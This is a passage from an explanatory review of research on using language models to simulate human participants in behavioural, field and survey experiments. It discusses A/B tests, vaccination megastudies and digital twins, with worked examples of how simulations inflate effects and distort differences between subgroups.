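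People tend to prefer a sure option when outcomes are described as gains and a gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses. In the framing study, the models often preferred the sure option in both cases, so they didn't match the direction of people's preference for losses.

The comparison of effect sizes is slightly unfair to the models because it uses the original estimates, which later studies often lowered. For example, the original gap between offers in the ultimatum game and the dictator game was 1.58 standard deviations, but two later estimates put it near 0.40. A model that produced 0.40 would appear to understate the effect by far. This can't explain most of the errors, though, since the models overstated effects more often than they understated them.

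Longer personas did not reliably help. Telling a model to act as a human participant made no clear difference. Adding demographic details raised the average score by 0.034, but then adding a life story barely changed it, because the score rose for some effects and fell for others.

### Stronger reasoning

*Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) compared models of different reasoning ability on a game about queues. Four people decide in turn whether to buy a product that is equally likely to be worth $3.50 or nothing. Waiting costs $1 per period, and each earlier buyer makes the wait one period longer. In one version, some participants know what the product is worth. The others then buy less often when the queue is empty, because an informed person might have passed the product up.

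GPT-4o missed this inference. In both versions of the experiment, it computed the product's average value, $1.75, subtracted the cost of waiting and bought only when the queue was empty. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 also failed to reproduce the human results from the original instructions. After Kong and colleagues added a description of both versions, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 succeeded. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 also needed an instruction to form a belief, consider what the visible cue suggested and update the belief.

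That instruction contains much of the answer. Kong and colleagues explain that such prompts can be based on the original study's theory of why people behave as they do, but not when the experiment is meant to test that theory. Their success criterion was also lenient, requiring only a significant effect in the right direction. With both additions, one of GPT-4o's two effects was about 40 percent as large as in humans, and the other was nearly twice as large.

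Stronger reasoning brought the models closer to people here because the people were reasoning well. The same happened in a crowdfunding game from the same paper, where the added instruction told the model to apply Bayes' rule, the textbook method for updating beliefs. In tasks where people depart from textbook reasoning, better reasoning could make a simulation worse. In the 11 to 20 game, an ideal optimiser who had seen the students' answers would always ask for 17, which only a third of them chose. Aher and colleagues had this problem when newer models answered obscure factual questions too accurately. A strong model may still be better at following an instruction to think only two steps ahead, and Manning and Horton's method would use it that way.

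None of these studies tested the strongest current models. The newest model Kong and colleagues tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, and most models in the 2026 benchmark were small or inexpensive.

### The tasks closest to replacement

The best candidates for replacing human participants with language models are tasks in which one person makes repeated choices with clear payoffs, such as picking between slot machines, because researchers have millions of recorded decisions to train on. Even for these tasks, the evidence is stronger for predicting a real participant's next choice than for generating a whole session. The next best candidates are new variants of a game, provided that people have already played a random sample of games from the same family. Tasks that reveal human errors, such as framing effects, look least suitable, along with games that depend on guessing what others know.

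A decisive test would combine the strengths of these studies. Researchers would define a family of tasks in advance and sample from it at random, including pairs of tasks whose instructions are worded similarly but mean different things. The model would generate every choice from the first trial onward without seeing any human choices. As in the test proposed for survey experiments, researchers would record the model's predictions before collecting human data, then measure how well a second group's choices predicted the first group's. If the simulation predicted the first group as accurately as 30 new participants did, a researcher could use it in place of 30 participants for other tasks in that family.

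## Field experiments and real behaviour

The flu agency wants more people to get vaccinated. A higher average on a seven-point scale helps only if more people then go to the pharmacy, and neither a questionnaire nor a laboratory game can show whether they do.

### What a prompt leaves out

A simulated participant always reads the reminder, because the program puts it in the prompt. A real recipient may have changed phone numbers, or may glance at the message while driving and forget it. Suppose an agency adds a sentence to its vaccination reminder. If 90 percent of the messages arrive, 60 percent of recipients read theirs to the end, and the sentence makes readers 5 percentage points more likely to get vaccinated, then sending it raises vaccination by 0.9 × 0.6 × 5 = 2.7 points. At best, a simulation estimates the 5-point effect of reading the sentence, which overstates what the agency gains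 by sending it.

A prompt leaves out habit, timing and the influence of other people, as well as stakes. The bus driver who skipped last year's vaccine may have skipped it for twenty years, and one text rarely changes a habit like that. A reminder may lead people to get vaccinated in October instead of December, so an effect that looks large after a week can disappear by the end of the season. The driver's wife may book for them both, or a neighbour in the treatment group may pass the message on to someone in the control group, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Researchers can write any of this into a prompt, but they first have to know which parts matter, and they often run field experiments to find that out.

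Stated intention can also rise without any change in behaviour. Suppose the reminder moves 300 of every 1,000 people from 3 to 4 on the agency's scale. The average rises by 0.30 points, the same effect as in the agency's survey experiment. If only people who answer 6 or 7 go to the pharmacy, the reminder produces no extra vaccinations.

Market researchers face the same gap between what shoppers say they will buy and what they buy. In *LLMs reproduce human purchase intent via semantic similarity elicitation of Likert ratings*, Maier, Aslak and colleagues (2025), a team from the consultancy PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, simulated 57 consumer surveys about personal care products, for which they had 9,300 human responses. Models give unrealistic ratings when asked for a number, so the team had the model answer in a sentence and measured how close its meaning was to that of a reference sentence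 for each point on the scale. The simulated ratings agreed with the human ones about 90 percent as well as a repeat survey of people would be expected to.

That is a very good score, but both sides of the comparison are questionnaire answers, and neither records whether anyone bought toothpaste. Suppose that simulated ratings correlate with survey ratings at 0.9, and that survey ratings correlate with sales at 0.5. Given only those two figures, the correlation between simulated ratings and sales could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83. A company that already trusts its surveys could save money by simulating some of them, but it would learn nothing new about how well surveys predict sales.

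### Picking the right conclusion out of three

In the largest test on field experiments, a model predicted published findings instead of playing the participants. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) started from 6,544 papers published in four leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024. They used Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to identify 319 that reported field experiments, then to extract a description of each study and, separately, its conclusions.

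Claude turned each conclusion into a three-option question, as in the team's earlier observer mode. One paper had found that receiving housing vouchers reduces employment, so the other options were that vouchers increase employment and that the two are unrelated. A GPT model answered each question 20 times. The better of two prompts had it first list the factors that should determine the answer. The team used a different company's model to prepare the questions to prevent the answers from leaking into the test.

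GPT-4o, the best of the three models, chose correctly 78 percent of the time on 276 of the experiments and 76 percent of the time on all 319. The paper's abstract wrongly gives the 78 percent figure for the full set. When Chen and colleagues checked the extracted conclusions by hand, they threw out 377 of 1,638 because they were incomprehensible or did not appear in the original papers. They also removed the numbers from 86 of the remaining conclusions, so this test, too, covers only the direction of effects.

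Blind guessing would score 33 percent, but a fair baseline would be higher because researchers usually test treatments they expect to work, and journals mostly publish effects. Suppose 85 percent of the conclusions report an effect and 80 percent of those effects go the way a reader would expect from the description. Someone who always picked the expected direction would then score 0.85 × 0.80 = 68 percent without any specific knowledge of field experiments. Chen and colleagues compare models and prompts with one another but not with a rule like this, so nobody knows how far the 78 percent exceeds what such a rule would score.

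The average also obscures large differences between conclusions. On the full set, GPT-4o was right at least 90 percent of the time on 1,165 conclusions and at most 10 percent of the time on 278. Asking the model again therefore doesn't help much, because if the agency trusted only the conclusions on which it kept giving the same answer, the agency could still be wrong on as many as 278 of 1,443, or 19 percent.

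Chen and colleagues attribute the split to gender, ethnicity and social norms. Their own figures support this only in part:

| Conclusions about | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gender, favouring women or disadvantaging men | over 87% |
| Gender, favouring men or disadvantaging women | 74% |
| Ethnicity, positive in tone | 94% |
| Ethnicity, negative in tone | 80% |
| Socioeconomic status | 78% |
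| Social norms | 74% |
| All conclusions | 76% |

No topic falls more than two points below the overall score, so these topics can't explain the 278 conclusions that the model nearly always got wrong. The gaps within a topic are more worrying. GPT-4o was 13 points less accurate when a finding favoured men than when it favoured women. This fits Ning Li's explanation for the failures on sensitive survey experiments, that models lean towards socially acceptable answers. An agency using the model to check whether a reminder works less well for women would be relying on it where it is less accurate.

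The results are broken down by topic and year but not by country, so a model could score well on the whole archive but poorly on experiments in poorer countries. Crockett and Messeri raise this risk about narrow benchmarks. The overall score is of little use to an agency working with recent migrants.

### How much of the score could be memory

These papers were all published, most of them before GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. The model would score 78 percent if it had memorized none of the conclusions and got 78 percent of them right, or if it had memorized 45 percent and got 60 percent of the others right (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.78).

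Chen and colleagues compared accuracy by year of publication to tell these cases apart. Accuracy was slightly higher for older papers than for more recent ones, which is consistent with mild memorisation. However, it was highest for the few papers from 2024, a pattern memorisation would not explain. The comparison is weak anyway, since many of the 2024 articles may have been online as working papers before October 2023.

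The same team's fifteen-paper study included a better but much smaller check. Chen and colleagues added five papers from 2024 and confirmed that none had a public preprint before GPT-4 Turbo's cutoff. The model's accuracy in choosing conclusions ranged from 10 percent on one paper to 100 percent on another and averaged 60.2 percent. The standard error of that average is about 19 points, so it is compatible with the 66 percent on the original fifteen papers and also with much lower accuracy.

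The fifteen papers are more informative one at a time, because observer mode and participant mode failed on different experiments:

| Experiment | Observer mode | Participant mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tempting audiobooks that people could hear only at the gym | 69% | 0% |
| Letters to discourage tax evasion | 72% | 0% |
| Recognition for employees | 67% | 100% |
| Customer service chatbots with human touches | 32% | 100% |
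| Showing how popular a choice is | 0% | 33% |

People say they should go to the gym and pay tax, but often don't. A model playing a gym member may agree to exercise whatever the offer, which would leave no difference between the groups. This explanation is a guess, because the samples in participant mode were tiny and the instructions incomplete. Still, the pattern suggests that describing an experiment to a model can work where having the model play a participant fails.

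The earlier study also attributed the model's failures on popularity and reciprocity to social norms. In the larger archive, accuracy on social norms was only two points below average. The apparent weakness in a few papers was much smaller with more data, though the two studies also used different models.

### Megastudies

A ranking of reminders is most useful when it predicts what people do. Milkman and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment much like the flu agency's in *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies*. They sent 22 text reminders to Walmart pharmacy patients and counted vaccinations over the next three months. The reminders raised the vaccination rate by 2.0 percentage points on average, from about 29% to about 31%. The most effective one told patients twice that a vaccine was "waiting for you", and neither experts nor lay people had predicted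 that it would do best.

Detecting effects this small takes large samples. An effect of two percentage points on a base of 29 percent is about 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for the agency's effect on stated intention. Detecting it 80 percent of the time takes about 8,100 people per group instead of 700. Simulation is therefore most appealing for field experiments, but it also needs to be most accurate there. For vaccination, GPT-6 Astra's median error of 0.053 standard deviations in Vivalt's test would be about 2.4 percentage points, which is larger than the average reminder's effect.

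GPT-4's predictions were less accurate for the 606 effects in the *Nature* study's 15 megastudies than for the survey experiments, as measured by correlation with the actual results. They were still about as accurate as pooled expert forecasts, but that means less if experts are poor at predicting which treatments will work best, as they were with the Walmart reminders.

Some megastudies measure survey answers and others measure behaviour, so a correlation pooled across both kinds doesn't show the agency how well a model predicts vaccinations. Suppose the true effects of its candidate reminders on vaccination have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. By the earlier calculation, picking the top tenth of the simulated ranking gains r × 1.75 × 0.5 points over a random pick, where r is the correlation between simulated and true effects. If r were 0.5 for vaccinations, the gain would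 be about 0.44 points, or 4,400 extra vaccinations per million people. If the model predicted answers well but r were only 0.1 for vaccinations, the gain would be about 900 per million. Even that would be worth having from a simulation that costs almost nothing, provided that the agency doesn't cancel the field test because of it.

### Amazon's marketing tests

Companies run thousands of field experiments a year, mostly as A/B tests, which randomly show visitors one of two versions of a page. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, simulated 67 past comparisons of marketing banners and similar material at Amazon, where the outcome was whether a customer clicked.

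Each simulation used digital twins of 1,000 customers from the original test. A general-purpose model received a customer's profile and a description of the banner and predicted whether the customer would click. Each twin responded to both versions, in random order. Using the same twins for both versions cut the standard errors by a factor of about 2.4 compared with splitting them into two groups.

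The simulation got the direction of the effect right in 70 percent of the tests. Hut and Masoero also report sign overlap, which compares the probability that the new banner is better, as estimated from the real data, with the simulation's estimate. If the real test gives 60 percent and the simulation gives 99 percent, the overlap is 1 − |0.60 − 0.99| = 0.61. The average overlap was 0.70, and guessing would give 0.50.

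Launch decisions matched less well. Hut and Masoero sorted each test into launch (a probability above 0.66 that the new version is better), harmful (below 0.33) or inconclusive. The simulation agreed with the real data on 41 percent of tests, with a standard error of 6 points, which is barely distinguishable from the 33 percent expected from guessing. In the example above, the real result is inconclusive, but the simulated result is launch. The simulated effects were far too large, so the simulated results were nearly always conclusive. Roughly a third of the real tests were inconclusive, so a simulation that never returned that verdict would reach only about 47 percent agreement if it got the direction right on 70 percent of the other tests.

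Hut and Masoero reduced the overshoot without using the results of the tests they were predicting. They had the model predict how often each customer had clicked in the period before the test, when both arms saw the old banner. By comparing these predictions with the real clicks, they fitted a curve that turns the model's raw answers into realistic click rates, then applied it to the simulated test. On 16 of the experiments, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 77, after subtracting noise in the real results, so the typical error fell to roughly a ninth of its size (√77 ≈ 8.8).

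The improvement is large, but the correction only shrinks the simulated effect and can't change its sign, so it can't fix any of the tests in which the simulation favoured the wrong banner. Suppose each simulated customer answers yes or no, and the curve converts a yes into a 6 percent chance of clicking and a no into a 2 percent chance. If 30 percent say yes to the old banner and 40 percent to the new one, the raw effect is 10 points and the corrected effect is 0.10 × (6 − 2) = 0.4 points, still in favour of the new banner.

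A forecast of zero effect would also have had a small squared error, because most of the real effects were small. Hut and Masoero don't make this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from predicting the effects of these particular banners and how much from making every prediction small. The curve is also fitted only to how often customers click, not to how they respond to a change, so it works only to the extent that the model exaggerates both by a similar amount.

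A simulation that gets the direction right 70 percent of the time can still save money. If a team has 100 candidate banners, half of them better than the current one, and tests only those predicted to do better, it tests 50 banners, of which 35 are better, and discards 15 good ones. Hut and Masoero warn that the discarded banners may disproportionately be those that help customers whom the model represents badly, such as infrequent shoppers. For the agency, they could be the reminders that would have reached people who never visit a pharmacy.

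All 67 tests had already finished. Before a new test, nobody knows exactly which customers will see the banner, so the twins would have to be based on a guess. Hut and Masoero call this the main piece still missing.

### Upworthy's headlines

The website Upworthy tested different headlines for the same story on its readers, and researchers later released the results of thousands of these tests. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, predicted a typical user's click rate for each headline in this archive. The full paper is Persson (2026), *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*. The raw predictions recovered only 39 percent of the human treatment effect, so they understated the gain from a better headline by more than half.

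Real data from other Upworthy tests could correct the predictions, but only with a flexible method. After a linear correction, the estimate was still 3.8 standard errors from the human result. Random forests and boosted trees, which can fit curves and thresholds, brought it within sampling error.

Spotify describes the archive as a near-ideal case for a language model. The treatments are short, similar texts, the outcome is a click, and the training data contain many texts about what makes headlines work. A new layout or pricing scheme would be harder for a model, and few companies have thousands of past tests of a single kind to learn from. The flu agency has a text but no archive, and its outcome is an injection some weeks later.

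### Why the two errors point in opposite directions

The most likely explanation is that the models in the two simulations had different tasks. Amazon's model had to decide for one customer at a time. If a banner offers members a discount and the profile describes a keen shopper, yes is the sensible answer, and the model gives it for most keen shoppers. Real customers mostly don't look at the banner. Hut and Masoero say the model responds more decisively than customers do when little is at stake.

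GPT-4o mini had to estimate a click rate for a typical reader. A forecaster who knows that most headlines get similar click rates will give similar numbers for two versions of one headline, and so understate the difference. Suppose the real click rates are 2.0 and 2.4 percent. A model playing individual readers might click on one version 30 percent of the time and the other 45 percent, an effect of 15 points instead of 0.4. A model estimating rates might give 2.50 and 2.66 percent, an effect of 0.16 points, or 40 percent of the real one.

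The studies also differ in the model, the company and the material, and neither tested this explanation. A simple test would be to ask the same model both kinds of question for both sets of experiments.

Whatever the cause, no single correction factor will work for both the surveys and Upworthy. Halving the raw Upworthy predictions, as GPT-4's survey results would suggest, would leave 39 / 2 ≈ 20 percent of the real effect. Multiplying by 1 / 0.39 ≈ 2.6 would be right on average for Upworthy but would turn the twofold overstatement in the surveys into a fivefold one. Even within Upworthy, a straight-line correction failed, and a fixed factor is a simpler form of that correction. As Spotify points out, a factor can also go out of date when the model's supplier updates the model.

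### What the agency could stop doing

An agency with a record of past reminders and their results could skip some field tests. It could simulate responses to fifty new versions, use the record to correct the predictions, and test only the most promising versions. This makes the most sense when the new versions are short texts like the old ones and missing a good one would do little harm. A company that tests banners every week already meets these conditions.

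The agency still needs the field test for any decision that depends on the size of the effect, and for anything that isn't a text, such as opening pharmacies on Sundays. None of the experiments in this section shows that a model can predict how much a new kind of intervention will change behaviour, and Spotify argues that past data can never establish this for an untried treatment.

The fairest test would be to register a language model's forecasts before a vaccination megastudy. It would follow the test proposed for survey experiments, with each message's vaccination rate after three months as the outcome. The model's forecasts should be compared with the experts' predictions, the average effect of past reminders, and a survey in which real people read the messages and state their intentions.

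The sample would have to be very large. If the true effects of the messages vary by 0.5 points, then with 8,100 people per message even perfect forecasts would correlate with the measured results at only about 0.70. With 30,000 per message, the correlation would rise to about 0.88.

The survey of real people would show where the error comes from. If people's stated intentions predict vaccinations well and simulated intentions don't, the model is imitating survey respondents poorly, and a better model may help. If neither predicts vaccinations, imitating respondents more accurately wouldn't help, and researchers would do better to train models on records of what people did.

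## Differences between people, subgroups and individuals

An agency that sends everyone the same reminder mainly needs to know the reminder's average effect. It may also want to know whether the reminder puts some people off, whether it works as well for people who left school early, or which patients a nurse should phone instead. A simulation can predict the average effect correctly and still not help answer these questions.

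### The average persona

Suppose the agency surveys 100 retired bus drivers with the same age, income and vaccination history. Sixty rate their chance of getting vaccinated at 5 out of 7 and forty rate it at 2, so the mean is 3.8 and the standard deviation is about 1.5. A model that gave every persona the most common answer would return 100 fives, and one that gave the rounded average would return 100 fours, which nearly matches the mean but has no spread. To match the drivers' answers, a model would have to answer 5 sixty times and 2 forty times, even though all 100 prompts are the same.

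Simulated participants tend to give typical answers and so vary less than people do, a tendency called the "average persona". Training on raw text should in principle teach a model how often people give each answer. But most text doesn't reveal its author's job, age or medical history, so the model has seen few examples of what people like the one it is simulating say, and common answers dominate. Developers then train the model to be helpful, often using people's ratings of its replies. This rewards the single reply that seems best, so the model is less likely to give the second most common answer as often as people do.

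In an early and extreme example, *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) ran 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each. Only the model's random sampling varied between runs. In six of the studies, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer to a central question in at least 99 percent of runs. It chose a kiss from a favourite film star over $50 in all 1,040 runs. It placed itself at the conservative end of the political scale in 99.6 percent of runs, so the researchers had no liberals to compare with the conservatives.

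Researchers can make a model's answers more random by raising a setting called temperature. This widens the spread of answers, but it adds the same kind of randomness to every persona. The simulated answers of a man who has refused every vaccine and a neighbour who has never missed one would both become more erratic, but the simulation would not represent the differences between them any better.

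### How a narrow spread inflates an effect

Suppose a reminder raises people's average rating by 0.2 points, and their answers have a standard deviation of 1.0. In the model's simulation, the average rises by 0.3 points and the standard deviation is 0.5. The standardised effect is 0.2 / 1.0 = 0.2 for people and 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 for the model. The simulated effect is three times as large because the rise in points is 1.5 times as large and the standard deviation is half as large.

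The narrow spread also lowers the standard error, which makes it easier for the reminder's effect to reach statistical significance. With 100 people per group, the human standard error is 1.0 × √(2/100) ≈ 0.141, so the human effect is 1.4 standard errors from zero, short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. With the same number of simulated participants, the standard error is 0.071 and the effect is 4.2 standard errors from zero, well above the threshold.

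A researcher who planned the human study from these simulated results would recruit far too few people. Detecting a standardised effect of 0.6 with 80 percent probability requires about 44 people per group, but detecting an effect of 0.2 requires about 390. With 44 per group, the study would detect the real effect only about 15 percent of the time, and the agency would probably drop a reminder that works. Dividing the simulated difference by a standard deviation from an earlier human survey removes part of the error, giving 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.3 in this example instead of 0.6.

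People tend to judge an expensive example of a cheap kind of gift as more generous than a cheap example of an expensive kind. This effect was 0.78 standard deviations in a large human replication and 9.25 in a replication with GPT-3.5.

A narrow spread of answers can also distort the difference in points. Suppose a reminder adds half a point for undecided people, who answer 3, 4 or 5, and has no effect on anyone else. If 40 percent of people are undecided, the average effect is 0.2 points. If the simulated answers bunch in the middle and 90 percent of personas count as undecided, the simulated effect is 0.45 points. This may be one reason simulations so often overstate effects, though the same bunching would make them understate the effect of a reminder that moves only people with strong views.

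### Subgroups

One of the first careful tests of simulated survey respondents cast doubt on advocates' frequent claim that simulation can supply subgroups too small for an ordinary survey to reach. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas defined by demographic and political characteristics and asked how they felt about various social and political groups. The average ratings came close to those of real respondents in the American National Election Study, but they varied less. The researchers then ran the same regressions on both sets of answers to estimate how ratings change with a characteristic such as age or party when the others stay fixed. Of the coefficients from the simulated data, 48 percent differed significantly from the human ones. The same prompt also gave different results in April and July 2023. That model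 is now outdated, but later tests have found much the same combination of reasonable averages and unreliable relationships between people's characteristics and their answers.

A simulation that understates the variety within groups can exaggerate the differences between them. Suppose 60 percent of pensioners and 40 percent of younger adults intend to get vaccinated, and the two groups are the same size. If the simulation gives each persona its group's most common answer, all the pensioners will intend to get vaccinated and none of the younger adults will. The gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 100, although the overall figure is still correct at 50 percent.

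The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared digital twins with high-quality polls of real people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a chapter of the same report, found that the synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4 was slightly more accurate for Republican samples, but that study measured accuracy in predicting treatment effects, while Pew measured accuracy in estimating opinions.

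Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result, has found the same gap between totals and subgroups. According to its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, simulated answers to frequently asked political questions in the company's first test came within 4 percentage points of the human figures overall. The average error within subgroups was 10 points, and it could reach 30 for the smallest. Some of the subgroup error is noise in the human poll. Percentages for a subgroup of 50 people have a standard error of about 7 points, but noise of that size would almost never produce an error of 30.

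A model that exaggerates group differences can be worse than one that ignores them. Suppose half the public supports a policy, with 45 percent support in one group and 55 percent in another. Using the overall figure for both groups misses each by 5 points, while a model that returns 30 and 70 percent misses each by 15. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) tested three leading models on ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found that their answers for groups were less accurate than the survey's overall average applied to every group.

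Ratto's results suggest that shrinking every simulated gap by a fixed proportion would not correct the models' errors. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. They erased differences in reported access to services, which an agency would need to know when deciding where to send a mobile clinic. Accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. These are often the people a health campaign most needs to understand.

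Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson proposed in 2025 that, because online text seldom records its author's identity, a model asked for the view of, say, a blind person draws on what everyone has written about blind people as well as on what blind people have written. When they compared models' answers with those of group members and those of outsiders imitating the group, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' for several identities. This fault is harder to notice than a narrow spread of answers, because the researcher reading the answers is often an outsider too and will find an outsider's idea of the group plausible. Wang and her co-authors found ways of prompting that reduce the problem but don't remove it.

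### Copies of individuals

A demographic persona can't distinguish two bus drivers with the same demographics. Digital twins also use what each person has said. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. A model then answered survey questions as each person, with that person's transcript in its prompt. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

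The study became known for a figure of 85 percent, which the 2024 version reported for the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. This figure is a relative accuracy, meaning the simulation's agreement with a person divided by that person's agreement with their own answers two weeks later. In the paper's 2026 revision, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the interview-based simulation matched 69.4 percent of people's answers, and people matched 79.5 percent of their own, so the relative accuracy is 69.4 / 79.5 ≈ 87 percent.

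| Method | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Always the sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

Always choosing the most common answer, which uses no information about the individual, scores 75 percent on the relative scale. The two-hour interview raises the score by 12 points, to 87 percent. Someone who sees a figure of 85 or 87 percent and assumes that the scale starts at zero would greatly overestimate the improvement.

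A model can also match a person's answers more often than the person's own answers match each other. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88 percent of the time. Two of their answers will agree with probability 0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 79 percent. A model that always predicted the usual answer would match 88 percent of the time, for a relative accuracy of 88/79, or about 111 percent. A simulation with a relative accuracy of 100 percent could therefore still be improved.

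The transcripts contained the direct answer to about one in ten scored questions and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Randomly deleting 80 percent of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent, so an agency that wanted to simulate individual patients might not need two hours of each patient's time.

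### Old answers and new tasks

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is a public dataset for building language-model twins of individual people. More than 2,000 Americans each answered over 500 questions on topics including personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. Twins built from the dataset predicted held-back answers with 72 percent accuracy, which is 88 percent of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. However, the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the people, and the researchers had not compared them with simpler personas.

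Largely the same team then ran the missing comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the participants back for 19 new studies, all preregistered, and 1,784 people took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. The team put the same questions to each person's twin and to personas with less information. Their accuracy score is one minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range, so an average error of one point on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

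| What the prompt said about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers did not significantly improve accuracy over 14 demographic facts, but they did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who score high have twins that score high. Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. For example, if two bus drivers answer 2 and 4, demographic personas might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both methods miss each driver's answer by one point, but only the full twins put the drivers in the right order.

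A correlation of 0.2 is of little use to an agency that wants to single people out. Suppose a nurse can phone the 10% of patients whose twins are least willing to get vaccinated. By the earlier top-tenth calculation, those patients' willingness would average 1.75 × 0.197 ≈ 0.34 standard deviations below the mean for all patients. The gap would be 0.25 with demographic personas and 1.75 with perfect twins.

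Park and colleagues report much higher correlations. Peng and colleagues point out that this is partly because Park's team first correlated each person's answers with their twin's across questions. A model can score well on that measure without any information about the individual, because almost everyone prefers a holiday to a visit to the dentist. The nurse needs the correlation across people for each question.

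Even for averages, the twins were a weak substitute for a survey. Their mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.352 standard deviations on average, about the error expected from surveying fewer than ten randomly chosen people.

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

- Insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers of a model told nothing about the person than to the person's own.
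- Stereotyping. The twins' answers were closer still to those of the demographic personas, as though most of the 500 answers had made little difference.
- Representation bias. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate habits of religious attendance.
- Ideological bias. The twins gave more trusting answers about other people and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
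- Hyper-rationality. The twins knew too much and reasoned too well. They failed to reproduce some well-known human errors in new tasks.

To check for leakage, the team tested the twins for the default effect (people's tendency to stay with a preselected option). The twins showed a strong effect in a classic published task but none in a newly designed one, so they would have passed a validation that relied on famous experiments.

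The evidence for the first two distortions is weaker than it looks. A person's answers contain noise that no twin can predict, and this alone puts a twin's answers further from the person's than from those the same model gives to another prompt. Good forecasts should also vary less than the answers they predict. If a forecast correlates with people's answers at 0.2, the version that minimises the error has only a fifth of their spread. Kolluri and colleagues' trained model showed the same conflict between matching individuals and matching the spread.

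### Whether richer data will close the gap

The usual reply is that these are early results, and that better models with better data will do better. Park and colleagues make the strongest case for this in their 2026 revision. They measured eight distortions that other researchers had reported, first with demographic prompts and then with interviews and survey answers combined. The richer prompts closed a median of 53.5 percent of the gap between simulation and people:

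| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average strength of association between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Distance from people's choices towards the earnings-maximising ones, in games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

They also reversed one of Peng's findings. Simulations based on demographics agreed with a model told nothing about the person 75 percent of the time, but with the person only 61 percent of the time. With interviews and survey answers, the simulation agreed with the person more often, by 73 percent to 64. The accuracy gap between education groups fell from 6.9 points to 2.7. The team also trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on other participants' data, including their answers to the target questions.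 It reached 75.2 percent accuracy and closed 69.3 percent of the gap. The same model trained on demographics alone reached only 62.2 percent, so the detail about each person improved accuracy.

The two teams also report different findings on political bias. DAPLab, the Columbia University lab that hosts the twin project, reports that richer persona descriptions made simulated results more progressive. Park and colleagues found almost no partisan lean when the details came from people's own interviews and surveys.

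Other attempts have been less encouraging. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur in place of GPT-4.1, and none produced clearly better twins. Morris, Leff and Enns ran four experiments in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, also for Verasight, and found that newer models and more data didn't help. A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating, which pollsters ask about constantly, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions.

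The results are consistent if richer data help mainly with questions that resemble something the person has already discussed. Park and colleagues predicted social attitudes from interviews and surveys about people's lives and attitudes, although they removed duplicate questions. The extra data didn't improve their predictions for five games played for real money. The average error was 0.27 of the scale with demographics alone, 0.29 with all the data, and 0.28 when always predicting the average choice. Peng's studies were more like the games, because they asked people to do new things. A direct test would measure Peng's 164 outcomes in the interviewed participants and simulate their responses with the newer model.

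The remaining inflation of effects is large. Simulated answers to the survey items had 0.70 times the spread of human answers, which alone would inflate a standardised effect about 1.4 times (1 / 0.70). If the spread in the experiments was about as narrow, most of the 8.2-fold inflation came from simulated participants reacting too strongly to the treatment, and more personal detail corrects that only indirectly. The estimate rests on only five experiments, and the interval for the share of the gap closed runs from 27 to 73 percent.

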